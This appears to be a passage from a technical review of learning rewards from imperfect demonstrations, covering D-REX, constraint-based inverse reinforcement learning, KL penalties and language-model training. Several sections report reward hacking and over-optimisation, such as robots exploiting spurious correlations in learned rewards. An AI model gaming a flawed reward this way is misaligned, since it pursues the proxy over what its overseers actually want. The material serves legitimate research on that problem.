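| Source of the weaker runs | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy score | Ant correlation | Ant policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
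| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Added noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstrations for the new methods scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. The SSRR figures come from the 2020 paper, which used slightly weaker demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, the penalty on weights led to a policy that scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration. On Ant, all three new methods did worse than the average demonstration.

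The assumed order of the imitators was sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues report that in Ant, a penalty of 10 produced an imitator that behaved randomly, while penalties of 1 and 100 produced good ones. They expect that no single way of weakening a policy will suit every task. A learner without the true reward therefore has to guess which way will suit its task.

The table also suggests that correlation poorly predicts what happens when a learner optimises a reward. Using fewer demonstrations gave an average correlation of about 0.94 in both tasks, but both resulting policies were worse than the average demonstration. On HalfCheetah, SSRR had almost the same correlation, and its policy scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration it learned from.

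### Accurate rankings and bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem under conditions that ought to favour the learner. Their team included Daniel Brown, the first author of the D-REX paper. They added noise to an expert policy trained on the true reward, then labelled more than 52,000 pairs of runs correctly according to that reward. The inferred rewards ordered new pairs of the same kind very accurately, but optimising them produced bad policies:

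| Task for a simulated robot | Pairs ordered correctly | Success rate with inferred reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most runs approached the person's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction was nearly always an improvement, so the learner rewarded the direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and sometimes behind it. Noise had produced many runs that spilled food but few in which the spoon went too far.

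These policies scored higher on the inferred reward than the ones trained on the true reward, so the optimiser was not the cause. When Tien and colleagues used runs from partly trained programs instead of noise, as in the T-REX experiments, the results were similar or worse. D-REX could therefore fail in the same way as the delivery robot, even if all its labels were correct.

### Longer games and mixed demonstrators

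*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) tested D-REX on a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of boats. The reward it learned did not clearly rise when the learner's team scored or fall when the opponents scored. The paper attributes this partly to the rule about when clips may start, which D-REX takes from T-REX. That rule tends to make the reward rise as the game goes on, which doesn't suit a game in which a team can fall behind.

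Crowley and colleagues' method still ranks runs by noise, but it discards any pair in which the less noisy run had a lower score or a worse result. It also compares whole games instead of clips. Its reward followed the score much more closely, even for games that were better than any in its training data. However, the improvement came partly from the true reward, because the method filters pairs by score, and the score is what the teams are playing for. They have so far compared the rewards only with the score, and have not trained a policy on them.

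*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) adapts D-REX by generating the noisy runs inside a learned model of the environment. It also ranks every human demonstration above every run by the cloned policy. This extra rule makes sense if copying errors make the cloned policy worse than the person. But if the cloned policy has averaged out some of the person's mistakes, as the chess models did, the rule ranks the policy's better runs below the person's worse ones.

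Adding noise is least reliable for making rankings when some of the demonstrations are very bad. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021), D-REX and SSRR both performed poorly on two simulated robots when the data came in equal parts from five policies, ranging from near-optimal to worse than random. The paper's explanation is that adding noise to behaviour that is already worse than random may not make it any worse, so the automatic labels can be wrong. This explanation was not tested separately in the paper, but it matches the case where route C is worth 3. Neither method records which policy produced each run, so neither can give more weight to the better demonstrators.

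## Combining several demonstrators with stated limits on their errors

Knowing which demonstrator produced each run is more useful if the learner also knows something about how good each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues assume the learner is given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal. None of them has to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need a model of why they make mistakes.

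### From limits to constraints

If demonstrator k has a limit of δₖ, the inferred reward must satisfy

J(π, R̂) ≤ J(demonstrator k, R̂) + δₖ for every policy π

This method applies the earlier near-optimal fit, with slack δ, to each demonstrator. The joint feasible reward set contains only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, and Kim and colleagues also scale returns so that none can exceed 1. This gives a limit such as 0.1 a fixed meaning.

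The upper bounds v(s) from the test for one optimal demonstrator can be used here too, but their average over the starting states only has to come within δₖ of demonstrator k's return, for every k. The same bounds apply to every demonstrator because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not on who is demonstrating. Each new demonstrator therefore adds one linear inequality.

Adding a demonstrator can remove rewards from the set but never restore any. The true reward stays in the set only if each demonstrator's stated limit is at least as large as that demonstrator's real shortfall.

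### The limits permit a gain without predicting one

If we correctly state that the commuter loses at most 4 in reward a day by always taking route B, the true rewards become feasible. But rewards of 0, 1 and 0, under which the commuter is optimal, remain feasible too, because an upper limit on someone's mistakes doesn't rule out their making none.

Adding demonstrators does not change this. One of Kim and colleagues' proofs uses a reward that gives the same amount to every state-action pair that any demonstrator has visited, and nothing to the rest. Every demonstrator then collects the maximum at every step, so this reward satisfies any set of limits and has a predicted gain of zero. A new demonstrator who visits other pairs can rule out this reward. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of the time elsewhere, limiting the new demonstrator's error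 to less than 0.2/50 = 0.004 rules it out. But the same construction then works on the enlarged set of visited pairs.

### Two tasks and two half-competent demonstrators

Suppose a run consists of two tasks, each with a choice between actions x and y. In both tasks x is right and earns 1, while y earns 0. The first demonstrator plays x then y, and the second plays y then x. Each earns 1 out of a possible 2, so we correctly give both a limit of 1. (For simplicity, each reward here lies between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum over the two tasks.)

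| Candidate reward | First demonstrator's shortfall | Second demonstrator's shortfall | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is right in both tasks | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| y is right in both tasks | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| x is right in task 1, y in task 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| y is right in task 1, x in task 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| x and y are equally good | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With only the first demonstrator, the third reward would be feasible, and under that reward the first demonstrator is perfect. Adding the second demonstrator rules it out, but a milder version, in which the right action is better by only half a point, is still feasible.

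The constraints give no basis for choosing between "always x" and "always y". Swapping the labels x and y in any reward swaps the two demonstrators' shortfalls, and since their limits are equal, the swapped reward is feasible whenever the original is. If a learner gives each reward and its swapped version equal weight, its expected gain from always playing x is exactly zero.

### Breaking the tie with a bad policy

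Kim and colleagues choose among the feasible rewards by using a baseline, a policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators. They pick the feasible reward that maximises

average return of the demonstrators − return of the baseline

If we know that "always y" is bad, this difference is 1 under the first reward in the table, −1 under the second and 0 under the last. No feasible reward gives a larger difference than the first, so the learner picks that one. It then plays x in both tasks, a combination neither demonstrator showed, and its predicted and true gains over each demonstrator are both 1.

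The baseline determines the direction of the change. If someone had wrongly named "always x" as the bad policy, the same rule would have led the learner to play y twice and lose 1. When there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest using a policy that acts at random. Here that would leave the tie in place, because random play has the same average return as the two demonstrators under every reward.

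The baseline also needs demonstrators who get different things right. If the commuter always takes B and C is named as the bad route, the learner gives B a reward of 1 and the other two routes 0, because this maximizes the gap between B and C when rewards add up to 1. The learner still recommends B.

The limits still cap the predicted gain, as a single slack did. If the stated limits in the two-task example had been 0.5, the rule would still have led to x twice, but with a predicted gain of 0.5. With limits of zero, all the actions tie.

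### Two theorems about recovering the best policy

Kim and colleagues ask when the limits leave only rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal. They measure the mismatch as the largest amount by which that policy falls short of optimal under any remaining reward.

The paper's first recovery theorem gives a useful bound only when the data include near-optimal behaviour. For any mixture of the demonstrators, the mismatch is at most the average of their limits, weighted as in the mixture, plus the total difference between how often the mixture and the best policy visit each state-action pair. If a mixture departs from the best policy 2 percent of the time, the total difference is 0.04, because the missing visits and the misplaced ones both count. With an average limit of 0.01, the mismatch is at most 0.05. In the two-task example, every mixture plays the wrong action half the time,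 so the total difference is 1. That is as large as any return on this scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this example.

The second theorem replaces closeness with coverage. It requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator and some correct reward satisfy two conditions:

- The demonstrator has almost used up their limit under the correct reward.
- The best policy beats that demonstrator by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one.

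The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, so that reward is removed from the set. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough to remove all the wrong rewards.

This condition is harder to satisfy than the word "coverage" suggests. Between them, the two demonstrators above show the right action in both tasks, yet they do not rule out the reward that favours y in both. Under a correct reward, the best policy never does worse than a demonstrator, so the second condition requires the wrong reward to rate the best policy strictly above at least one demonstrator. In almost any task, reversing the true reward produces a reward that rates the best policy worst of all, which cannot meet this requirement. As stated, the theorem can therefore only guarantee a mismatch large enough to include the reversed rewards. The proof also works if the two margins are equal,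 but a reversed reward then meets the conditions only if some demonstrator's limit is no larger than the guaranteed mismatch, so high accuracy again requires a demonstrator close to optimal.

Even a mismatch of zero only puts the learner where it would have been after watching an optimal demonstrator.

### Constraints compared with pooled data

The main argument for separate constraints is that bad demonstrators cannot outvote a good one. Suppose action a is better than action b. One good demonstrator takes a 99 percent of the time and has an error limit of 0.01. Many bad demonstrators always take b and have an error limit of 1, which rules out no rewards. If a reward favours b, the good demonstrator loses 99 percent of the difference between b and a, so that difference can be at most about 0.01, however many bad demonstrators there are.

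A maximum-entropy learner fits one reward to all the demonstrators' choices. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators will make the learner favour b by a large margin, even if it uses the stated limits on their errors to set a separate beta for each person. By their formula, if beta is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, 22 bad ones are enough to put b ahead by at least half the largest possible margin.

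A similar result has been proved for ranking methods such as T-REX and D-REX, but the example is less convincing. There are three actions, of which a is best. One demonstrator always takes a, two take b at least 95 percent of the time and otherwise a, and one always takes c. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the one that always takes c. Minimizing T-REX's loss then assigns the whole reward to b, because the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly takes b in two of the three comparisons.

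But a full ranking would also place the demonstrator who takes a above the two who usually take b. Adding those two comparisons moves the whole reward to a. The constraint method also had an easier problem in this example, since it received a limit of zero for the demonstrator who always takes a, which implies that a is best.

### The grid-world test

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner. The grid had 20 portals, each of which could carry a traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator used the portals they knew and otherwise took the best route without portals. In one version, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. In the other, the first knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew all 20 and was therefore optimal.

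Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps and had a stated error limit of 0.1. The error in the table is how far the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Stated limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
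| Each knows one more than the last | Stated limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The result for the narrow demonstrators is more interesting because none of them learned about more than one portal. Pooling their runs hardly helped the maximum-entropy learner, but it reduced the constraint method's error by almost 90%.

The error measure would give a perfect score of zero to a reward that is the same everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. The selection rule avoids such rewards when they cannot separate the demonstrators from the baseline, but a low error still doesn't show that a policy trained on the reward would find the portals. Kim and colleagues credit the improvement to the coverage theorem, but adding demonstrators also changes the average that the selection rule compares with the baseline. The experiment does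 not separate this effect from that of the limits.

### The tool-use test

The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic questions. Each question required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew only one tool. When a step needed another tool, the demonstrator wrote "unknown" instead of the tool's name but still gave the correct numbers.

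The researchers trained the model to score responses and checked how often it scored a fully correct response above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over training with one to five demonstrators, this rate was 0.702 for the constraint method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, where guessing would give 0.5. The constraint method's rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy did worse than guessing because it fitted data in which most demonstrators got most tools wrong.

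The baseline helped the constraint method a great deal. Kim and colleagues built it by taking the correct response and replacing every tool name with "unknown". A demonstrator's response therefore differed from the baseline only where the demonstrator had used the right tool, so comparing the two revealed the correct calls. Building this baseline required already having the correct response.

The researchers did not report the true return of a policy trained on the inferred reward in either experiment. The results are evidence that, given a suitable baseline, the method can find a better reward than maximum entropy does, but they do not directly measure an improvement in true return over the demonstrators.

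### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the idea, in which the learner knows that one expert is optimal and has an upper limit on the error of each of the others. The paper's example is a racing team that can watch its professionals, its test drivers and its young talents.

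No policy can have a predicted gain over the optimal expert, because every reward consistent with the assumptions makes that expert optimal. The imperfect experts give information about actions that the optimal expert rejects. Suppose the optimal expert takes action 1, an imperfect expert takes action 2, and both then behave identically. The optimal expert's choice shows only that r(1) ≥ r(2). If the imperfect expert is known to be at most 0.5 worse than optimal, then r(1) − r(2) ≤ 0.5 as well. When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, this second constraint rules out a quarter of the reward pairs that satisfy the first.

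Poiani and colleagues prove that an imperfect expert limits how bad an action can be only if that expert takes the action and the optimal expert does not. This supplies some of the information missing from an optimal demonstration, because an action that a nearly optimal driver regularly takes is unlikely to be catastrophic. The most useful imperfect expert performs almost as well as the optimal one but behaves very differently.

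Learning from the imperfect experts as well takes at least as many samples as learning from the optimal expert alone, and it may take many more if the imperfect experts take some actions only rarely. The analysis assumes the learner can request a sample in any state. Poiani and colleagues leave the more practical case of a fixed set of recordings for future work.

They also consider lower limits, which state that an expert is at least a certain distance from optimal. A lower limit does force a predicted gain, because every feasible reward must have a policy that beats that expert. In the two-task example, if each demonstrator is stated to fall short by at least 1, only the first two rewards in the table remain. The learner knows that an improvement of 1 exists, but choosing x twice is optimal under one reward and choosing y twice is optimal under the other, so it still needs the baseline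 to choose between them.

### Where the limits could come from

A limit on someone's shortfall is a statement about the true reward, which nobody has given the learner. Poiani and colleagues show that we can sometimes calculate one without knowing the reward, if we know why the demonstrator falls short. For example, suppose a demonstrator plans perfectly but discounts the future at γ′ instead of γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and unscaled returns, the shortfall is at most

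2 × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]

For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 1.8, compared with a largest possible return of 10. For 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is also 10, so it rules out nothing. They derive a similar formula for a demonstrator who is optimal for slightly different dynamics, such as a driver used to another car.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend tuning them, starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking performance on held-out examples. This requires a way to recognise good performance, which the demonstrations do not supply. Tightening the limits too far also excludes the true reward. If the designer wrongly declares the first demonstrator in the two-task example to be perfect, no feasible reward can favour x in the second task.

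*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* does not need stated limits on the demonstrators' errors. Its learner keeps a weight on every candidate reward and never rules one out completely. It lowers the weight of rewards under which the demonstration is suboptimal, by an amount that grows with the shortfall, and raises the weight of rewards under which its own latest answer is suboptimal. The lowering step never reduces the weight of a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, so it still favours rewards under which the demonstrator cannot be beaten.

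### Estimating expertise from the data

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to estimate how good each demonstrator is instead of requiring stated limits on errors. In their model, demonstrator i pursues the true reward plus a personal bias bᵢ and acts with a personal beta. The learner fits the shared reward, the biases and the betas together by maximising the probability of the recorded behaviour.

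They show that fitting a single maximum-entropy policy to the pooled data yields the demonstrators' average true return, if everyone supplies the same number of runs. Their own model can do better, but the true reward is only one of many that fit equally well, because the data can determine at most each person's own reward, R* + bᵢ. For example, a shared reward of zero fits just as well if each person's bias is taken to be their entire reward.

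To prevent this, the neural-network version of Beliaev and Pedarsani's method penalizes the squared size of the biases. The penalty pulls the shared reward towards the average of the personal rewards, so the method works best when people are biased in different directions. A habit all the commuters share would remain in the average. In the two-task example, the two demonstrators' apparent preferences cancel exactly, leaving x and y tied in both tasks.

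The simulated demonstrators in the experiments suited the method, because each had a separate, randomly generated bias. This table shows results for two control tasks with three demonstrators each, with returns scaled so that the best demonstrator's return is 1. The comparison method is the same learning algorithm without the estimates of expertise.

| Task | Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Without expertise estimates | With them |
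|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Biased and erratic | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole | Biased but consistent | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander | Biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander | Biased but consistent | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

With the estimates, the learner beat the best demonstrator in all four cases. Unlike the results for the constraint method, these are true gains, and nobody had to supply a limit or a baseline. On the simulated robot Hopper, the learner combined one expert run with two worse ones. It did better than the comparison method on the same mixture, but not as well as training on the expert run alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that their reward will be better than an ordinary one.

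*Imitating the Imperfect* instead assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions. The learner can use these differences to separate the two behaviours, even when each demonstrator follows the good one only 5 to 15 percent of the time. But the data fit equally well with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. As with "always x" and "always y", the learner needs outside information to choose, and here it asks an expert about at least one example.

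## How far to move from the demonstrated behaviour

Every method discussed so far ends with the policy that scores highest on the inferred reward. The learner can instead stop earlier, at a policy that differs only a little from the demonstrator's. It then gives up some of the predicted gain, but the rest is more likely to be real.

### Why errors matter more at a distance

Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards, so

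true gain = predicted gain + Σ [d_new(s, a) − d_demonstrator(s, a)] × [R\*(s, a) − R̂(s, a)]

where the sum covers all states and actions. An error in the inferred reward matters only where the new policy's visits differ from the demonstrator's. If the two policies behave identically, even huge errors cancel.

The errors also tend to be larger where the demonstrator rarely went, because little data constrains the reward there. Optimisation makes the problem worse, since when a policy has a high predicted return, part of that return often comes from rewards the learner has overestimated. *RENEW* (2026) describes the same problem in learners that plan with a learned model of their environment, where the policy "will find and exploit exactly those unreliable transitions".

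*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-case limit for language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words). If a response has at most H tokens, the true gain is at least the predicted gain minus 2H times the largest reward error. With 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, only a predicted gain above 10 guarantees an improvement. But the factor 2H allows for a new policy that has nothing in common with the old one. If only 5 percent of the visits change, the formula above guarantees an improvement when the predicted gain is above 0.5.

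This is the main argument for caution in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log without letting it try actions for itself. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle, because a learner that cannot try unfamiliar actions cannot correct its mistakes about them. According to *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025), some methods penalise or forbid departures from the data, while others stay close to it by making pessimistic estimates.

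Researchers have borrowed these ideas for offline inverse reinforcement learning. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) describes a method that penalises actions with little support in the log while it trains the policy. Kim and colleagues suggest building the caution into the reward, by penalising rewards that make an action optimal when no demonstrator took it. A learner that follows this rule strictly can recombine demonstrated actions but will never prefer a new one.

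### The best policy under a penalty

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision in which the demonstrator takes action a with probability P(a) and the new policy takes it with probability π(a), it is

KL(π, P) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / P(a)]

The divergence is zero when the policies are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. The learner chooses π to maximise

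Σ π(a) R̂(a) − λ KL(π, P)

where the penalty weight λ sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

Q(a) = P(a) exp(R̂(a)/λ) / Z

with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into λ ln Z − λ KL(π, Q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals Q, so Q is the best policy.

Now take the log-frequency reward that the Boltzmann model gives, R̂(a) = (1/β) ln P(a) + constant. Then exp(R̂(a)/λ) is proportional to P(a) raised to the power 1/(λβ), and the best policy is

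π(a) ∝ P(a)^(1 + 1/(λβ))

The learner therefore raises the demonstrator's probabilities to a power and rescales them. With a very large penalty, the power is 1 and the policy copies the demonstrator. As the penalty shrinks, the power grows and the policy approaches the demonstrator's most frequent action. Using a power of k is the same as sampling from a cloned policy at a temperature of 1/k, so the chess models that played at a temperature of 0.001 used a power of 1,000. In longer tasks, the best policy also depends on the rewards and penalties of later steps, so it is no longer a simple power of the demonstrator's probabilities.

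Only the product λβ matters, and the demonstrations do not determine β, so they do not show whether a given λ is cautious or reckless.

### The two commuters under a penalty

The noisy commuter takes routes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 percent of mornings, and the habitual commuter takes them on 30, 60 and 10 percent. The true rewards for routes A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0.

| λβ | Power | KL divergence | Predicted gain | True average, noisy | True average, habitual |
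|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.13/β | 8.5 | 6.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.21/β | 9.0 | 6.65 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.30/β | 9.5 | 6.42 |
| Near 0 | No limit | 0.51 | 0.39/β | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The KL divergence and the predicted gain are the same for both commuters on every row. For the noisy commuter, the true average rises throughout, so any penalty only reduces the improvement. For the habitual commuter, it rises slightly and then falls, and past a power of about 2.2 the learner would have done better to copy the commuter.

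The habitual commuter gains at first because rare actions shrink fastest. At a power of 1.5, trips on C fall by about half, from 10 to 4.8 percent, while trips on A fall only from 30 to 25 percent. The gain from dropping worthless trips on C outweighs the loss of some good trips on A. By a power of 3, C has almost disappeared, and raising the power further mainly amplifies the habit by moving trips from A to B, which loses 4 per trip.

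A small first step away from the demonstrated behaviour raises the average true reward exactly when the inferred and true rewards are positively correlated over the demonstrator's own choices. The correlation is almost 1 for the noisy commuter and 0.30 for the habitual one. It can also be negative, as it is for a commuter who takes B on 90 percent of mornings and A on the other 10 percent. This commuter averages 6.4, and squaring the choice probabilities and renormalising them lowers the average to 6.05. No penalty weight makes the learner better than this commuter, so the best it can do is copy them.

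No policy beats the demonstrator on a reward inferred under the optimality assumption, so the predicted gain is zero or less at every distance from the demonstrated behaviour. Adding a penalty for distance cannot change this, and it makes an exact copy of the demonstrator the best policy. The penalty is still useful when policies tie on the inferred reward. For the noisy commuter, breaking the three-way tie at random earns 5.33, while the penalty breaks it in favour of the commuter's own percentages and earns 7.8.

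### Actions or situations

In tasks with many steps, a learner can compare policies by the actions they take in each state or by the states they reach, and these two comparisons can give very different results. A driver who leaves the motorway one exit early changes a single action but then spends the rest of the trip on roads that may not appear in the data.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing policies by the states and actions they visit, and for using the chi-squared divergence, Σ [π(a) − P(a)]² / P(a), instead of the KL divergence. The paper proves that if the inferred reward correlates with the true one over the original policy's behaviour, then the inferred return minus a penalty based on this divergence is a lower bound on the true improvement. The penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker.

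The commuters show why this can help. Under a chi-squared penalty, each route's probability changes in proportion to how far its inferred reward is above or below the commuter's average. Until some probability reaches zero, the gain in true reward is proportional to the covariance between the inferred and true rewards, so if they are positively correlated, the gain keeps growing as the penalty weakens. For the habitual commuter, C reaches zero when A is at 23.5 percent and B at 76.5 percent. The true average is then 6.94, compared with at most 6.71 under the KL penalty. With a still weaker penalty, the learner moves trips from A to B, and the average falls towards 6 as before.

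Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In all four, penalising visited states and actions led to higher true reward than penalising actions alone, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the choice of weight. In some tasks, they found it hard to set an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. Designers wrote some of these rewards by hand. In the traffic task, for example, they used average speed as a proxy for commuting time. The results are therefore evidence about flawed rewards in general more than about inverse reinforcement learning.

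### Rewards that fit the data for the wrong reasons

A learned reward can depend on something that merely accompanies success in the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this causal confusion. In its example, a video game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level, so a program may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

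Tien and colleagues traced some of their robots' failures to such correlations. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training runs. The robot trained on the inferred reward folded its arm and spun. Its average return was 45.0 on the inferred reward and −42.7 on the true one, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for a robot trained on the true reward. More data of the same kind did not fix this. Increasing the labelled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the inferred reward's test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 percent and the robot's success rate from 4 to 10 percent, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

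Hiding information from the reward network did even more damage. In the feeding task, when the network had no information about the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the network had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without information about the food, so that information was hardly needed to do the task, although it was important for learning the reward.

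Tien and colleagues also measured how far some inferred rewards were from the true one, using a standard distance on which zero means the two are equivalent. The reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the kind of behaviour in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour of the policies trained on these rewards (0.707 against 0.598).

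The researchers then tried penalising the KL divergence from the training data, with four weights from 0.01 to 10. None of the weights helped, and the policies did even worse on the true reward. Two weaknesses in the test limit what this result shows about penalties. First, the researchers estimated the divergence with a classifier that they did not update as the policy changed, so the policy could learn to exploit the classifier's errors. Second, the training data ranged from expert play to random actions, so a policy could stay close to the data and still behave badly. A penalty on distance from a competent demonstrator is more useful because it favours competent behaviour.

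### Language models trained on fixed demonstrations

For language models, the learner can compute the KL penalty on actions directly, since both models give a probability for every token. Training with such a penalty is common, but it does not make a learned reward safe to optimise without limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues as the standard example of over-optimisation, in which optimising a learned reward too far eventually worsens performance on the true objective.

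Li and colleagues tested the log-frequency reward almost directly. They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each one further using the cloned model's log-probabilities as the reward. GPT-4o compared each further-trained model's responses with the cloned model's on three sets of prompts. The further-trained model's win rate ranged from 40 to 51 percent and was below 50 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total, and the reward favours short answers whether or not they are better.

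Win rates rose to between 55 and 67 percent when Li and colleagues used a different reward. For each token, they took the log-probability under the fully trained model and subtracted the log-probability under a copy saved halfway through the imitation training. This cancels most of the length bias, and the remaining reward is high for tokens that the second half of training made more likely. The extra information comes from assuming that the fully trained model is better than the half-trained one and that further change in the same direction will bring further improvement, much as T-REX could rank runs by date. These are gains over the cloned model, and the study did not compare the results with the demonstrations.

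Another approach is to keep refitting the reward as the policy changes. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both critic and policy. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and predicts which is the expert's. The policy gets a reward when the critic is wrong or outputs a tie, and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

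| Task and model size | Cloned policy | Refitted reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

The gains over cloning are large. But the policy is trained to be mistaken for the expert, so there is no reason to expect it to do better, and GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred its poems only a quarter of the time. The critic also needs a store of the policy's earlier answers. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics task fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as cloning.

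In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to recognise good reasoning. Its positive examples were the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reached the same answer. Its negative examples were the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted. Where the expert's answers are correct, checking the policy's answers against them amounts to giving the learner an answer key, so the demonstrations supply more than a record of behaviour.

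Accuracy depended heavily on how the critic's scores entered the reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 70.1 percent with cloning, 85.8 percent with a reward based on the critic's score at the end of each solution, and 38.4 percent with a reward that scored every token. The best version of the reward beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, though Fanconi and colleagues picked the best version after seeing the test results. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

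The same kind of reward was more dependable when it could move the policy only a limited distance. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers from a cloned model and kept the one with the highest learned reward. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of reward and subject they tried, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this method has a built-in limit on how far the policy can move. Choosing among 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the cloned model is at most ln 16, or about 2.8.

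Some recent methods use no demonstrations and instead reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that this sharpens the model's initial distribution, and that training succeeds at first and then collapses, a pattern that resembles the habitual commuter's. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse is worse when there are more training problems and when the starting model is less certain, because sharpening the answers to one problem also affects the others. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even after much longer training.

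### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The commuters' trips cannot show whether the right power is 1.5 or a thousand, since both commuters produce the same predicted gains. Caution alone does not settle it either. In a simulated task with two cubes, *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the penalty with the highest success rate was not the one that kept the policy closest to the data. Stronger penalties eventually lowered success without bringing the policy any closer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism makes the learner underrate and exclude good policies. The learner therefore needs further evidence.

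The learner could set aside some ranked runs and check whether the inferred reward orders them correctly. If these runs resemble the training runs, the check doesn't measure the reward's accuracy on a new policy's behaviour. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, some rewards that were 99.5 percent accurate on held-out pairs led to worse policies than rewards that were 98.5 percent accurate. Rankings of the new policies' own runs are much more informative, because they test the reward on what those policies actually do. For example, the habitual commuter could compare a month at a power of 1.5 with a month at a power of 3.

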